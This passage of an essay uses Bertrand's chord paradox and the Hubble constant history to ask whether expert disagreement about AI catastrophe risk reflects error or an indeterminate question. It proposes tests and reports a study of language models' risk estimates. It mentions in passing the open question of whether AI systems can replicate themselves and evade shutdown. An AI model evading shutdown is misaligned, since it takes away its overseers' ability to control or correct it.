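- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The points within R/2 of the centre fill a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method applies the principle of indifference, but to a different list of possibilities. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Most later writers agreed, but the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that it has exactly one answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so its answer, if it has one, can't depend on either.

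Jaynes pictured someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. If the straws cut one circle at evenly spread points, they won't cut a smaller circle inside it evenly, which rules out 1/3. If their midpoints are evenly spread over one circle, they won't be evenly spread over another circle slightly to the side, which rules out 1/4. Only the method that gives 1/2 produces the same pattern for every circle, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle, and the 128 that crossed it closely matched his prediction.

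Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, replies that the same requirements can produce all three answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being chosen. For instance, if the chord's midpoint is where a dart lands, darts spread evenly over the floor will also be spread evenly over any circle drawn on it, and the answer is 1/4. Jaynes's experiment confirmed the answer only for chords made by throwing straws. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, similarly objects that Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's.

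Jaynes also admitted that he didn't see how to apply his method to another old puzzle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If every proportion of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But if every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture that is three-quarters wine has a water-to-wine ratio of 1/3.

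Shackel distinguishes two ways in which Bertrand's question may lack a single answer. It may be underspecified, so that different meanings of "at random" turn it into different ordinary questions. Or its meaning may be clear and still allow no unique answer, as when a teacher asks for x and y given only x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20. Shackel thinks that Bertrand's question is general and perfectly meaningful, and that the principle of indifference fails to answer it. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further and proves that the principle, properly applied, is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. But *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) again claims to have found a unique solution. After more than a century, people still disagree about whether the question is indeterminate.

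### What each diagnosis predicts

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, like the value of the Hubble constant. The probability of catastrophe that today's evidence supports can't be measured the way the constant can. Asking for that probability is more like asking what an astronomer in 1975 should have believed about the constant, given the data of the time. As with Bertrand's question, the answer may depend on a starting assumption that the wording doesn't supply.

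The table compares what should happen to the gap between two estimates if one side is mistaken with what should happen if the question is indeterminate. The tests are ordered roughly by effort, starting with the easiest.

| Test | If someone is mistaken | If the question is indeterminate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the disputed terms | The gap remains, and the two sides can name a claim they disagree about | The gap remains, and the two sides trace it to starting assumptions that neither can show to be wrong |
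| Change the response format | People with a definite belief, even a false one, give equivalent answers, so the gap stays about the same | Answers may shift with the format, because the evidence favours no particular figure, and the gap shifts with them |
| Point out an inconsistency | Whoever made the slip corrects it, and the gap shrinks if the slip was causing it | Both sides can correct their figures without getting closer together |
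| Share all the evidence | The gap shrinks if someone lacked information, but may remain if someone reasoned badly | The gap may shrink at first, but some of it remains however long the discussion lasts |
| Wait for a crux to resolve | Events repeatedly surprise the mistaken side, which should then move | Events surprise both sides about equally, and the gap may shrink, grow or stay the same |

If replacing the terms makes the whole gap disappear, the dispute was merely verbal, and neither diagnosis applies.

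### Which tests have been run

Researchers have in effect applied the first test, Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word, to AI risk. Participants in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 collaboration worked from detailed definitions, and large gaps remained, so their disagreement wasn't mainly about the meaning of "doom".

The second test needs only another questionnaire. Changing the question's format cut the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with experts or superforecasters, or to have asked experts for the same estimate twice, weeks apart, without reminding them of their first answer. Both studies would be cheap, and they could show how much of the gap between experts and superforecasters comes from how people express small probabilities.

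An interviewer could point out each person's inconsistencies in perhaps an hour. For example, a researcher might put the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 0.12%, while both think a catastrophe can happen only if people lose control of AI. The interviewer asks each for the chance of losing control by 2100 and the chance that this would lead to a catastrophe. The researcher says 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. The sceptic says 10% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. If both trust these separate answers more than their original totals, the gap falls from a factor of 167 to a factor of 10. If they trust the totals more, they will change the separate answers and the gap will stay the same.

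Surveys of AI researchers have found inconsistencies only between groups that answered different questions, so a systematic study of individual forecasters would be useful.

Bertrand's paradox suggests another simple test: each side calculates the other's answer. A mathematician who prefers 1/3 can easily derive 1/2 by her colleague's method, so they disagree only about the method. The sceptic could likewise calculate the risk from the researcher's assumptions about how fast AI will progress, what goals it will have and how far to trust theoretical arguments. If she gets about 20%, and the researcher gets about 0.12% from the sceptic's assumptions, they disagree only about the assumptions. If she gets 3%, they also disagree about what follows from the assumptions, and at least one of them may have made a mistake in reasoning. Participants in the 2023 collaboration did part of this when they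 summarised one another's arguments, but a good summary doesn't show that both sides would get the same figure from the same assumptions.

Sharing evidence took the collaboration eight weeks and a lot of paid time, and at the end the concerned group's odds were still about 210 times the sceptics'. A repeat of the study should include a comparison group, which this one lacked.

Cruxes can take years to resolve, and this test is only partly complete because the question that mattered most to the sceptics, whether AI systems can replicate and evade shutdown, is still open. In the meantime, the organisers could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and check whether they have changed as those people predicted in 2023. Someone who said an event would double her estimate, but left it unchanged after the event happened, would need to explain why.

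### Why persistent disagreement proves little

An observer in 1985 who judged by whether opponents converge would have thought the size of the Hubble constant was an indeterminate question, although it had an answer. The two camps meant the same thing by "the Hubble constant", knew each other's arguments and had access to each other's published data, yet their values differed by a factor of about two. They had been arguing for roughly a decade, much longer than any organised discussion of AI risk.

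Unlike the participants in the AI debate, the astronomers could describe a measurement that would settle their question and estimate in advance how accurate it would be. Huchra's team aimed for an accuracy of 10%, enough to distinguish 50 from 100, and achieved it. In the AI project, even the best question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. This is weak evidence that the AI question is less determinate, or at least that nobody knows how to answer it yet. The evidence is weak because astronomers in 1930 couldn't have described the decisive measurement either.

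Finding no inconsistency is also inconclusive, since people can miss one for years or put up with one they have noticed. Hubble's own 1929 estimate of about 500 implied that the universe was 2 billion years old. Within a few years, geologists had dated rocks on Earth to about 3 billion years. Despite this contradiction, and a much lower value published by the astronomer Jan Oort, most astronomers kept using Hubble's figure until the 1950s.

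### Why agreement proves little

Hubble's figure also shows that experts can agree on a wrong answer. Nor does agreement show that a question has a correct answer. If every mathematics teacher taught only the second way of drawing a random chord, all their students would say that the probability was 1/2. They would agree because they had learned the same method, and Bertrand's question would be just as indeterminate as before.

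Something similar may explain why AI models agree about AI risk. When Kauk put the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models in November 2026, their median answer was 10%. The standard deviation of the AI researchers' answers to the same question had been five times as large. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher on average.

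The 241 models' answers are not independent, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which may well have included the survey question and its published results. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat published estimates, altered by the choices developers made in training them. Averaging the readings of 241 thermometers set by the same faulty one would remove the small differences between them but leave the shared error. Similarly, the differences between the models add only about 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty to their average, but that figure doesn't measure how close their answers are to the true risk, if there is one.

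Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as a simple echo. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model gave 7% at the lowest prices and about 13% at the highest. Models that reasoned at maximum length gave almost the same estimate as models at medium length, but the upper end of their stated uncertainty range was 2.7 percentage points higher. These patterns might reflect some understanding of AI, or they might come from differences in how developers train expensive models.

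Kauk suggests checking whether the models would give the same estimates if developers left published estimates out of the training data. A large change would confirm that the models had been copying. But if the retrained models still agreed on 10%, they might share a way of reasoning about new dangers, like the students who all learned the same way to draw a chord. Their agreement would be a reason to think the evidence supports 10% only if they still agreed after training that gave them different starting assumptions.

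### Disputes that are partly both

One dispute can involve both mistakes and indeterminacy. In 1975 the Hubble constant had a true value, but the evidence left a wide range open, and reasonable astronomers might have preferred different parts of it. An astronomer who said "somewhere between 50 and 100" would have been right. Sandage and de Vaucouleurs were wrong to treat narrow parts of that range as the only possibilities. Similarly, in Bertrand's chord problem, even if nothing makes 1/3 a better answer than 1/2, a student who chooses two random points on the circle and gets 1/5 has miscalculated.

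The evidence might rule out the extreme estimates without selecting one in the middle. If it permits any probability from 1% to 10%, both the sceptic's 0.12% and the researcher's 20% are mistaken. Suppose each moves to the nearest permitted estimate, the sceptic to 1% and the researcher to 10%. The gap between them falls from about 20 percentage points to 9, and the ratio of their odds falls from 208 to 11. Measured in percentage points or on a logarithmic scale of odds, about 55% of the original gap was due to error. The other 45% could remain without either person being mistaken, because the evidence permits both estimates.

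Asking how far people trust their own judgement can rule out some extreme estimates, though it doesn't help anyone choose between 1% and 10%. A forecaster who puts the risk at one in a billion may admit a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has misunderstood the whole subject, and that the risk would then be 1%. Her estimate should therefore be at least 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times her stated figure. Someone who is certain of catastrophe may admit a 5% chance of having misunderstood, in which case the risk would be 50%. His estimate should then be no higher than 97.5%.

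A disagreement can also be partly error and partly indeterminacy. Suppose the sceptic gives a 10% chance that AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future by 2100, and a 1.2% chance of catastrophe if it does. The researcher gives 80% and 25%, so their totals are again 0.12% and 20%. If several years of rapid progress then show that the sceptic was wrong about the speed of AI, and both settle on 80% for the first part, the sceptic's total rises to about 1% and the gap shrinks from a factor of 167 to about 21. They still disagree about what happens after AI displaces humans, and the evidence may be consistent with both 1.2% and 25%.

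Researchers could look for mixtures of error and indeterminacy by asking people for their own estimate and for the lowest and highest probabilities they would accept as reasonable. If a sceptic accepts 0.01% to 3%, and a concerned researcher accepts 2% to 50%, they agree that 2–3% is reasonable. Each could then explain why they reject the figures that only the other accepts. The sceptic, for example, would have to say why 10% is too high.
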